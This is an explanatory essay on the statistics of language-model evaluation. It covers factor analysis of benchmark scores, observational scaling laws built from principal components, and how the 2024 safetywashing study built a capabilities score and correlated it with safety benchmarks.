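In 2026 the ADeLe Team, which includes Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo, raised a more fundamental objection to asking how many abilities language models have. They argued that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that research on language models has had neither. They gave the conflict between three factors and one as an example. Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote the study that found three.

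Their argument about the population starts from the fact that factor analysis only detects differences between the models in a sample. If all of them can do something, or none can, that ability produces no variance and so no factor. Suppose that all models fail at long calculations in one year, some succeed two years later, and eventually all do. An analyst would find a calculation factor only in the middle period, even though the models still have the ability afterwards. Human abilities vary in much the same way from one generation or country to another, so psychologists rarely have this problem.

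The spread of the sample affects even the size of the correlations. If an analyst selects models so that the standard deviation on one test is a fraction u of what it was, a correlation of r becomes approximately

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Two tests that correlate at 0.84, the average in Ilić's data, would correlate at 0.61 if the models' scores on one of them varied half as much. Leaderboards that mix tiny experimental models with the best available ones therefore tend to give a stronger general factor than comparisons of leading models only.

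The choice of tests matters because a factor can appear only if several tests draw on it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their tasks did not cover abilities such as writing poetry or novels. Psychologists spent decades assembling test batteries that cover the range of human abilities, but the ADeLe Team point out that tests for AI may need to cover a different range.

A related problem affects item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) calls this kind of method "populational", because it defines each system's ability relative to the other systems in the sample. A system's estimated ability may change when researchers add more systems, even if the system stays the same.

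In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, the ADeLe team, propose defining the abilities in advance. They use 18 scales to rate how much each question demands of abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. For each scale, they plot a model's proportion of correct answers against the level of demand and fit a curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided that the question demands less on all the other scales. The curve uses only that model's answers, so testing another model does not change it. However, the list of abilities depends on the researchers' judgement, and the method needs many varied questions to make up for using only one model's answers.

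Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, although the ADeLe Team also object that these two claims are inconsistent. If all models are good at translation and bad at counting letters, standardising each column removes that pattern, because it subtracts the average score on each test. The standardised scores show only how models differ from one another, and a single factor may describe those differences well even when every model is jagged in the same way.

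Given this objection, neither 2023 study can establish how many abilities language models have in general. Their factors can still summarise how the models in one table differ on that table's tests, but a new generation of models or a different set of tests requires a new analysis.

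## Principal components as predictors of new tasks

A factor that summarises one table of scores would be more useful if it also predicted how the same models do on tasks outside the table. Psychologists call this predictive validity. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later do better in their degrees. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested whether the principal components of benchmark scores have predictive validity.

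Ruan and colleagues started from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Researchers usually fit such a formula to one family of models, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Most families have only three to five members, which is too few for a reliable curve, and training more models is expensive. Pooling many families would give more data, but the same amount of compute produces much better models in some families than in others. They therefore replaced compute with component scores calculated from published benchmark results, and called the resulting formulas observational scaling laws.

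### Three components from eight benchmarks

The team collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no instruction tuning. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, Winogrande (common-sense puzzles about what a word refers to), XWinograd (similar puzzles in several languages) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

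Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing. The team filled each gap with the benchmark's average, then ran PCA and replaced the average with the value predicted from the model's PC1 score. They repeated the PCA and replacement until the values stopped changing. This pulls the filled-in scores towards PC1, but with so few gaps it can hardly have affected the results.

PC1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret PC1 as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They call PC2 reasoning because it emphasises mathematics and programming. They call PC3 programming.

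The name "reasoning" is a little misleading for PC2. If you multiply each benchmark's weight on PC1 by its weight on PC2 and add up the products, the total must be zero. So if PC1 has only positive weights, PC2 must have some negative ones. A high PC2 score then means that a model is good at mathematics and programming relative to its other scores, so a weak model can have a higher PC2 score than a strong model.

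The 80% is also hard to compare with the shares in other studies, because the team centred each column without dividing by its standard deviation. They reasoned that most of the scores already ran from 0 to 1, but skipping the division gives more weight to benchmarks on which models differ widely. In a parallel analysis of instruction-tuned models on seven benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval largely determined the PC1 score, with weights of 0.67 and 0.51, while TruthfulQA had a weight of only 0.14.

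### From compute to capability to task

The first of the two main equations links training compute to capability:

S = θ log C + ν

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and S is the list of its three component scores. θ sets how fast each score rises with compute, and ν sets the starting level. Each family has its own θ and ν, so every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to a component score within a family, but that amount differs between families. For PC1, it is 0.52 in the Llama-2 family, 0.43 in Qwen1.5 and 0.17 in Pythia.

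A straight line explains at least 94% of the variance in PC1 within each of the twelve model families plotted. This means little for Llama-2, which has only three models, but more for Pythia and OPT, which have eight each. The other components fit a straight line less reliably. In four of the twelve families, the line explains less than half of the variance in PC2, and PC2 scores rise with compute in some families and fall in others.

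Ruan and colleagues describe θ as how efficiently a model family converts compute into capability, but θ also depends on how hard the benchmarks are. The Pythia models all score close to chance on MMLU, so MMLU adds almost nothing to their PC1 scores as they grow. Large models score close to the maximum on HellaSwag, which leaves them little room to improve. PC1 combines easy and hard benchmarks, so it can distinguish models over a wider range than any one benchmark can. Ruan and colleagues found that PC1 rose smoothly over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

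The second equation links capability to a new task:

Y = σ(β·S + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Y is the model's score on the task, from 0 to 1. β holds a weight for each component, so β·S is a weighted sum of the three component scores. The logistic function σ converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1. Its curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears 1, and α shifts the whole curve.

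The second equation is the same for every model family, so models from different families can share one scale. If a Llama model and a Falcon model have the same component scores, the equation predicts the same result for both on the new task, even if one needed ten times as much compute to reach those scores. The scale can also include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret, because S is calculated entirely from benchmark scores.

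To make the scale easier to read, the team converted β·S + α into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to get the same result. In a simplified example that uses only PC1, a Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ operations has a score of about 0.34 on its family's line, and a Llama-2 model would need about 2.6 times as much compute to match it.

One of the team's tasks was to unscramble the letters of a word. The fitted curve gives a score of 1% at 8.4 × 10²¹ Llama-2-equivalent operations, 9% at ten times that amount and 43% at a hundred times. Someone who tested only a few models might see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Researchers had called this task and others like it "emergent" for that reason.

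### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They ran the PCA on only these 47 models, so that it used no information about the other 30. The tasks included four "emergent" ones and GSM8K, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step. GSM8K was one of the eight benchmarks, so the team removed it from the PCA when predicting GSM8K or arithmetic. For the two arithmetic tasks, they also lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, because too many of the 47 models had nearly perfect scores.

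The table gives the root mean square error for the stronger models, in points out of 100.

| Task | Compute alone | PC1 alone | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 14 | 7 |

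Three components predicted performance better than compute did on every task in the table, usually by a wide margin. PC1 alone did worse than compute on two of the six tasks. Its error on subtraction was 60 points, while predicting 50% for every model could never be off by more than 50. The results therefore support using three scores much more than they support using one.

The errors for three components may be slightly too low, since the team chose three partly because it predicted best in most of their experiments. Adding a fourth component raises the error on unscrambling words from 5 points to 12. A later test avoided this problem because the team published their formulas in May 2024, then checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. With these models in the test, the error on the Persian questions was 6 points, compared with 14 when predicting from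 compute.

Compute predicted performance reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks whose scores Ruan and colleagues averaged. When the models used chain of thought, compute had an error of 5.7 points, compared with 9.8 for components. Without chain of thought, components did better, with an error of 5.5 points compared with 8.1 for compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks helped compute predict the scores by removing noise.

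They also predicted results on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The predictions for the best models were off by about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. But the test set was the top tenth of a small sample, essentially GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, so luck could explain the accuracy. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

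The comparison with compute is also a little unfair, because developers know a model's compute budget before training it but can calculate its components only after training it and running the benchmarks. Predicting the performance of a model that does not exist yet requires the first equation as well, and therefore the values of θ and ν for its family. *Sloth* (2024) offers a way to do this with less data. It assumes that compute affects a few underlying skills similarly in all families and that families differ only in efficiency, so one model from a new family is enough to estimate that family's efficiency.

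### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested PC1 alone as a predictor, using 38 models and the six benchmarks of a newer, harder version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group from the earlier ones. They excluded the benchmark they were predicting from the PCA, so that PC1 would not already include the scores being predicted. The error was 6.8 points for PC1, compared with 8.0 for ratings based on users' votes between chatbots, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date.

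PC1 did better here than in the 2024 tests, perhaps because the six benchmarks are more alike than common-sense puzzles and subtraction are. Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts without any scores from the new models, by extrapolating PC1 from the release date and then predicting the benchmark from PC1. For the leading models, this gave an error of 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 for extrapolating the benchmark directly from the date, although there were few leading models to test. To forecast agents' performance at software engineering and hacking, they used the chatbot ratings instead of PC1, because some leading models lacked the benchmark scores that PC1 requires.

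Kearns likewise found that components predicted held-out reasoning tasks better than model size did, with a mean squared error of 1.47 compared with 3.56.

The method is less accurate when many scores are missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied it to 84 mostly recent models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the scores available. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them. The median error was 5.9 points when the components came from the eight benchmarks with the most scores. It rose to 12.2 points when they first estimated all the missing scores, which is worse than the 10 or 11 points from predicting each benchmark's average for every model.

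Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, BenchPress, had an error of 4.6 points. It also describes each model with a few numbers, but it estimates them from whatever scores the model has instead of requiring a fixed set. They add that observational scaling laws are still better for predicting the performance of a model stronger than any in the table. Researchers continue to use these laws, including in new fields. For example, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) relates PC1 to models' performance on social science tasks.

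### Prediction does not require a single ability

These results show that scores on a few standard benchmarks contain information about performance on quite different tasks, and that two or three components retain much of it. This is good evidence that the components do more than describe the table of scores they were computed from.

It is harder to argue from predictive accuracy that PC1 is one underlying ability. The second equation uses the components only through the weighted sum β·S, so, as with rotated factors, many other sets of three scores would predict equally well. For example, you could replace PC1 and PC2 with their sum and difference, adjust β to match, and get exactly the same prediction for every model. Predictive accuracy therefore cannot show that the real abilities are "general capability" and "reasoning" rather than their sum and difference.

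Test scores can also predict one another without a common cause. In Thomson's dice experiment, no die counted towards all ten tests, but the results of nine would help to predict the tenth because they shared some of its dice. Preparation for the tests could also partly explain why scores are predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training models on the target tasks can make their performance look more predictable. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their equations don't account for the possibility that benchmark questions leaked into the training text.

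Some of the fitted formulas make little sense as descriptions of ability. In terms of the original benchmarks, the formula for three-digit subtraction has a weight of 34 on XWinograd, 20 on HumanEval and −8 on Winogrande. It is hard to believe that solving word puzzles in several languages helps a model subtract while solving them in English hinders it. When benchmarks are strongly correlated, many combinations of weights fit almost equally well, so the best-fitting one may have no meaning.

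Correlations from very few models can be just as misleading. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between a benchmark of professional work and one of web searching, but only five models had scores on both. All five were leading models, and the strongest overall tended to score highest on both.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a safety benchmark, can rise or fall as PC1 rises, depending on the model family. In the 2024 data, they fall from 48% to 33% between the smallest and largest Pythia models but rise from 38% to 60% between the smallest and largest Qwen1.5 models, although PC1 rises with compute in both families. A logistic curve based on PC1 alone can only rise or only fall, so it cannot fit both trends, and the correlation between PC1 and TruthfulQA scores will depend on which families are included.

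## The capabilities score in the 2024 safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues wanted a single ranking of models by capability that they could compare with any safety benchmark. They therefore kept only PC1, and they call a model's position on PC1 its capabilities score. However, Ruan and colleagues found at about the same time that three components predicted performance on new tasks better than one.

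### The models and benchmarks

The team tested 26 chat models and 27 base models from eight developers. Anyone could download the models, which ranged in size from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. It analysed chat and base models separately, so the scores of a base model and its chat version are on different scales.

The table lists the 12 benchmarks they used, with the Spearman correlation between the models' results on each benchmark and their capabilities scores. The last column gives the results of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, which the team tested separately.

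| Benchmark | Content | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0.90 | 0.95 | 87 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 0.89 | 0.90 | 96 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | 0.89 | 0.92 | 84 |
| COPA | Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 0.88 | 0.81 | 100 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from exams | 0.86 | 0.86 | 58 |
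| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.85 | 0.94 | 92 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 0.84 | 0.96 | 94 |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.83 | 0.93 | 84 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.81 | 0.87 | 69 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mixture of difficult tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 | 83 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.62 | 0.84 | 83 |

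In a later breakdown, Ren and colleagues classified seven of these benchmarks as common sense, three as knowledge (MedQA, ARC Challenge and MMLU) and two as mathematics. None of them tests programming or the ability to carry out a long task as an agent. The study's measure of general capability therefore mostly reflects the ability to answer short questions.

The version of the study that the team published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, uses 14 benchmarks, 22 chat models and 24 base models. One of the two extra benchmarks is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the 12-benchmark version, Ren and colleagues treat GPQA as a safety benchmark because its creators proposed it for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Whether a benchmark is classed as capability or safety therefore depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

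For image-recognition models, the team used each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, as its capabilities score instead of computing one with PCA.

### Calculating the score

The capabilities score is the PC1 score described earlier, a weighted sum of a model's standardised results:

capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight.

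The main text of the 12-benchmark version describes this as PCA on the standardised results, which would normally mean using Pearson correlations, but an appendix mentions Spearman correlations as an intermediate step. According to the fuller explanation in the conference version, Ren and colleagues derived the weights from the table of Spearman correlations and applied them to the standardised results, not the ranks. Each benchmark's weight therefore depends on how the models rank, but the size of a model's lead on a benchmark still affects its score.

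The safetywashing study used Spearman correlations because outliers can distort Pearson correlations. This was sensible, since one model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, accounts for a quarter of the variance in the published chat scores. It does so badly at everything that it can make all the benchmarks look more strongly correlated than they are among the other models.

Ren and colleagues give two sets of figures for PC1's share of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. One version has 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models, and another has 73.8% and 76.9%. The use of ranks probably explains this difference too. The second pair agrees with the published scores. Twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the variance is 8.84 (73.7%) for the chat scores and 9.22 (76.8%) for the base scores. The first pair is probably the share of variance in the ranks, which the conference version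 reports for its own 14 benchmarks (71% for chat models and 72% for base models).

These percentages add little information beyond the average correlation between the benchmarks. For chat models, that average was 0.675. By the formula given earlier, the share must then be at least 70.2%, and the reported share was 70.8%. The version with the 73.8% figure gives an average correlation of 0.744, but those two numbers cannot describe the same table, because an average of 0.744 would require a share of at least 76.5%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking of models, but anyone quoting the headline figure should specify whether it refers to ranks or scores.

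### The scores themselves

A chat model one standard deviation above average on all 12 benchmarks would have a capabilities score of about 3.5. The best chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, equivalent to being 1.4 standard deviations above average on every benchmark. The table shows some of the other scores, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Chat version (of 26) | Base version (of 27) |
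|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1st) | 4.09 (3rd) |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2nd) | 4.47 (1st) |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 2.46 (7th) | 4.28 (2nd) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (10th) | 0.43 (13th) |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 0.93 (11th) | 1.91 (11th) |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 0.76 (12th) | 2.14 (9th) |
| Deepseek 7B | −0.62 (15th) | −2.46 (21st) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (26th) | −7.80 (27th) |

The chat version of Llama-3 8B scored higher than the chat version of Qwen-1.5 72B, even though the Qwen model has nine times as many parameters. Among the base versions, Qwen-1.5 72B scored much higher than Llama-3 8B.

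The two chat models' scores differ by only 0.34. A model would gain that much by doing a tenth of a standard deviation better on every benchmark, or 1.2 standard deviations better on just one, so a problem with a single test could have reversed their order. The base models' scores differ by 1.71, or about half a standard deviation on every benchmark, so that gap is much less likely to be an accident.

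Chance errors on individual questions probably aren't the whole explanation, because other Qwen chat models also did worse than their base versions would suggest. Qwen-1.5 110B fell from second place to seventh, and Qwen-1.5 14B from twelfth to sixteenth. The eight Qwen base models ranked exactly in order of size, but among the chat versions the 32B model beat the 72B.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning for conversation made the Qwen models worse at these tests, or improved the other developers' models more. The format of the questions may also have contributed. The team ran the tests with the default settings of existing software, mainly a public tool called lm-eval-harness. By default, this tool gives a chat model the plain text of a question, without the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply in the model's training data. On many multiple-choice tests, the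 tool also compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of having it write one. Fine-tuning can change those probabilities without changing the model's knowledge, and some models may perform better than others with an unfamiliar format.

GPT-4o's results suggest that answer format affected scores. It scored 83% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, but only 69% on GSM8K, which consists of much easier school problems. Ren and colleagues marked GSM8K by exact match, so the software probably failed to recognise some correct answers that GPT-4o wrote in an unexpected form.

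A capabilities score measures how a model performs under one set of testing conditions, so small differences between chat models may reflect those conditions more than ability. The score still distinguishes well between models of very different ability, such as Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 7B, whose chat versions scored 4.58 and −1.86.

### Why MATH agrees least with the others

Each benchmark contributes to the capabilities score, so some of its correlation with the score is automatic. Even if the 12 benchmarks were unrelated, each would correlate at 0.29 with their equally weighted sum. The observed correlations are far higher, so most of the benchmarks do rank the models similarly.

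Among chat models, MATH is the exception, with a correlation of 0.62 with the capabilities score. This implies an average correlation of about 0.47 with the other 11 benchmarks, compared with 0.675 across all pairs. Ren and colleagues suggest that MATH and LAMBADA may measure more distinct capabilities, and that fine-tuning explains why the correlations differ between base and chat models.

MATH correlated at 0.84 with the scores of the base models, most of which came from the same families as the chat models, so a distinct mathematical ability does not fully explain its lower correlation among chat models. Some developers may have trained their chat models harder on mathematics than others did, and differences in how chat models write their answers could also have lowered the correlation. With only 26 chat models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, so part of the difference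 between MATH and the other benchmarks may be chance.

### PC1 compared with a plain average

The simplest way to combine the benchmarks would be to average each model's standardised results. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post introducing the study, a reader asked why the team hadn't done this. One of the authors replied that PC1 gives more weight to benchmarks that better distinguish between models, and called this a more principled way to choose the weights. They also expected an average to give very similar qualitative results.

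That expectation is almost certainly right. For chat models, an equally weighted sum of the standardised ranks accounts for 70.2% of the variance, while PC1, which uses the best possible weights, accounts for 70.8%. No other component can account for more than the remaining 29.2%, so the equally weighted sum can come this close to PC1 only if it consists almost entirely of PC1. The two must therefore correlate at more than 0.99. Replacing PC1 with an average would change the order of a few closely matched models at most.

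The argument that PC1 is more principled is weaker. After standardising, a benchmark's weight depends on how well it agrees with the other benchmarks, not on how far it spreads the models apart. Judging by the correlations in the table, MATH has about three-quarters of the weight it would have in a plain average. Reducing its weight is a good idea if MATH disagrees with the other benchmarks because of marking errors. But if it disagrees because it is the only benchmark that tests difficult mathematical reasoning, PC1 gives less weight to an ability that a measure of general capability ought to include.

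An average is also easier to explain and reproduce, because its weights stay the same when the sample of models changes. PC1's main advantage is that it comes with a check on whether one number is a reasonable summary. If the benchmarks had fallen into two unrelated groups, the analyst would have seen this in the components but not in an average.

### Changing the inputs

Ren and colleagues tested the conference version of the score by removing one benchmark at a time and recalculating it. They measured the effect of each removal with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and looked at the five models whose scores changed most in relative terms. A *d* of about 0.2 is conventionally considered small and one of about 0.5 medium. For base models, they report that three removals had a small effect and none had a larger one. For chat models, six removals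 had a small effect and removing BIG-Bench Hard had a medium one.

*Safetywashing* also reports the percentage change in each model's score, which can be misleading when the score is close to zero. Removing MATH had an unusually large percentage effect on the base models Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B, but both have scores near zero in the 12-benchmark version. A change from −0.3 to −0.6 is 100%, but only a tenth of a standard deviation. A rank correlation between the old and new scores would have been more informative, because the later comparison with safety benchmarks uses only the models' ranks.

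If 12 benchmarks correlate at 0.675 with one another, their sum correlates at more than 0.99 with the sum of any 11 of them. The capabilities score therefore changes little when one benchmark is removed, but only because the other 11 are so similar.

Larger changes to the set of benchmarks affect the correlations more. The team calculated separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense, and compared each with the safety benchmarks. TruthfulQA, for example, correlated at 0.61 with the mathematics score, 0.77 with common sense and 0.86 with knowledge. The mathematics correlations may be too low, because that score uses only two benchmarks and one of them was probably affected by marking errors. Even so, a score based mainly on mathematics could lead to a different conclusion about a safety benchmark than one based mainly on knowledge.

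### Training compute and closed models

The capabilities score closely follows the amount of compute that developers used to train each model. Ren and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 in the conference version, and the 12-benchmark version gives 0.965 for base models. They estimated compute with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). So a model with a ninth of another's parameters takes as much compute to train if its developer uses nine times as much text. This may partly explain why an 8B model can compete with a 72B one.

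The correlation is so high partly because the chat models' training compute varies so widely, spanning nearly three orders of magnitude. If the logarithm of their compute varied only a quarter as much, a correlation of 0.96 would fall to about 0.65, according to the formula for restricted samples given earlier. Compute would then be a much poorer guide to which of two models has the higher capabilities score.

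The main analysis leaves out closed models, which people can use only through the developer's website or programming interface. The team explain that calculating the probabilities these models assign to possible answers was technically difficult, and that some of the testing software did not support the models. This excluded most of the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

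The one exception was GPT-4o, which Ren and colleagues added to the chat models in a separate run. They recalculated the score for all the models without LAMBADA and BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4o came first by a clear margin. In the conference version of this run, Llama-3 70B replaced Mixtral 8x22B as the best open chat model, while Llama-3 8B stayed ahead of Qwen-1.5 72B. But this run reused most of the test results, so it is not independent evidence that Llama-3 8B was better than Qwen-1.5 72B.

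### An old sample and saturated benchmarks

Eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and five are versions of Llama, so the sample contains less independent information than 26 unrelated models would. For example, if Qwen's chat models had trouble with the format of the tests, that would have affected almost a third of the sample.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The author who replied to comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledged that its results depend on both the models and the benchmarks, and did not claim that these results would hold for more capable models.

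At least nine of the 12 benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the results barely distinguish them. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 100% on COPA, 96% on PIQA, 94% on ARC Challenge and 92% on HellaSwag. Leading models have since passed 90% on MMLU, MedQA, GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard.

Standardising makes the effect of saturation worse because it magnifies the small differences that remain. Suppose the leading models all score between 97% and 100% on COPA, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The usual version of COPA has only 100 questions, so a model that gets one more question right gains a full standard deviation. On a benchmark where results are still spread out, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same gain would take a 10-point improvement. If COPA's results were pure noise, PC1 would give it a low weight, but a plain average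 would still weight it the same as every other benchmark.

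## What a correlation with the score shows about a safety benchmark

Researchers can use models' capabilities scores to check whether a safety benchmark ranks models in much the same order as capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark and the capabilities score, and called this the capabilities correlation. They write correlations as percentages, so 0.675 appears as 67.5%.

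Their argument that many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability has five steps:

1. The capabilities score measures what the 12 capability benchmarks have in common.
2. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average among chat models, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with the score is not very distinct from a capability benchmark.
3. Around half of the safety benchmarks have a high correlation with the score.
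4. Results on those benchmarks therefore mostly reflect capability, and a developer can improve them just by training a larger model on more text.
5. A developer who presents such an improvement as progress in safety is safetywashing.

They treat correlations below 0.40 as low, but add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The table gives some of their results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
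|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral questions correctly | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Picks the true answer over common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get past its refusals | −0.31 | −0.79 |
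| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.93 |

The figure of 0.675 is a slightly lenient standard because it describes pairs of single benchmarks, while a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a weighted sum of 12, in which some of the noise cancels out. A new capability benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the 12 would correlate at about 0.81 with their sum. ETHICS and TruthfulQA reach that level, and MT-Bench and GPQA come close. Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between chatbots, has a capabilities correlation of 0.62, which Ren and colleagues also count as high. That corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.52 with the individual benchmarks, so it is less like a typical capability benchmark than the comparison with 0.675 suggests.

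### How much 26 models can show

A correlation from 26 models is a rough estimate. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, which appears in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, is

tanh( arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)) )

where r is the correlation and n is the number of models. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where estimates would otherwise have a lopsided error, and tanh converts the result back. For a correlation of 0.40 and 26 models, arctanh(r) is 0.424 and the margin is 0.425. The interval therefore runs from about 0 to 0.69.

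So a benchmark at the threshold for a low correlation might be unrelated to capability, or it might be as closely related to it as two typical capability benchmarks are to each other. The strongest correlations are much more certain. The interval for TruthfulQA runs from 0.58 to 0.92, and the one for WMDP's biosecurity questions runs from −0.95 to −0.70. For human-written jailbreaks among chat models, the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.09, so there may be no relationship.

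The formula assumes that the models are independent, but the 26 chat models are not, since many come from the same few families. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* gives a similar formula and warns that genetic evaluations also violate this assumption. If the 26 models contained only as much information as 13 independent ones, the interval for a correlation of 0.40 would run from −0.22 to 0.79.

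Later work shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents when they had seven models. This suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole developers instead of single models, to allow for similarity between models from the same developer. For one correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, this gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, compared with roughly 0.33 to 0.90 from the formula that treats models as independent.

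Low correlations are also hard to interpret because noise in a benchmark pulls them towards zero. Suppose a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 0.80 with capability, but chance accounts for three-quarters of the variance in its results. The observed correlation would then be about 0.40, and adding more models would not bring it closer to 0.80. A benchmark can also have a low correlation because nearly every model gets full marks. Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, so its correlation of 0.47 is little evidence about morality or capability.

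### A correlation with a known cause

The argument works best for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when they can rely on a model's answer.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. In the simplest case, a model gives every answer the same confidence c and gets a proportion p of the answers right. Its expected Brier score is then

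(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, depends only on accuracy and shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Ren and colleagues give the general version, which averages both terms over all the levels of confidence a model uses.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but always states 80% confidence. Its confidence is off by 15 points, but its score is much better, at 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. A developer could replace the first model with the second and report a large improvement on a calibration metric even though calibration got worse.

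Ren and colleagues correlated the Brier score with accuracy on the same dataset instead of with the capabilities score. After they reversed the Brier score so that higher was better, the correlation was 0.955 for chat models on MMLU and 0.985 for image-recognition models on ImageNet. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20 for the chat models and 0.15 for the image models.

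The Brier score's correlation is stronger evidence than the others because accuracy's effect on the Brier score follows from its formula, not just from a sample of models. The effect will therefore hold for future models too. The formula also points to the remedy, which is to drop the refinement term.

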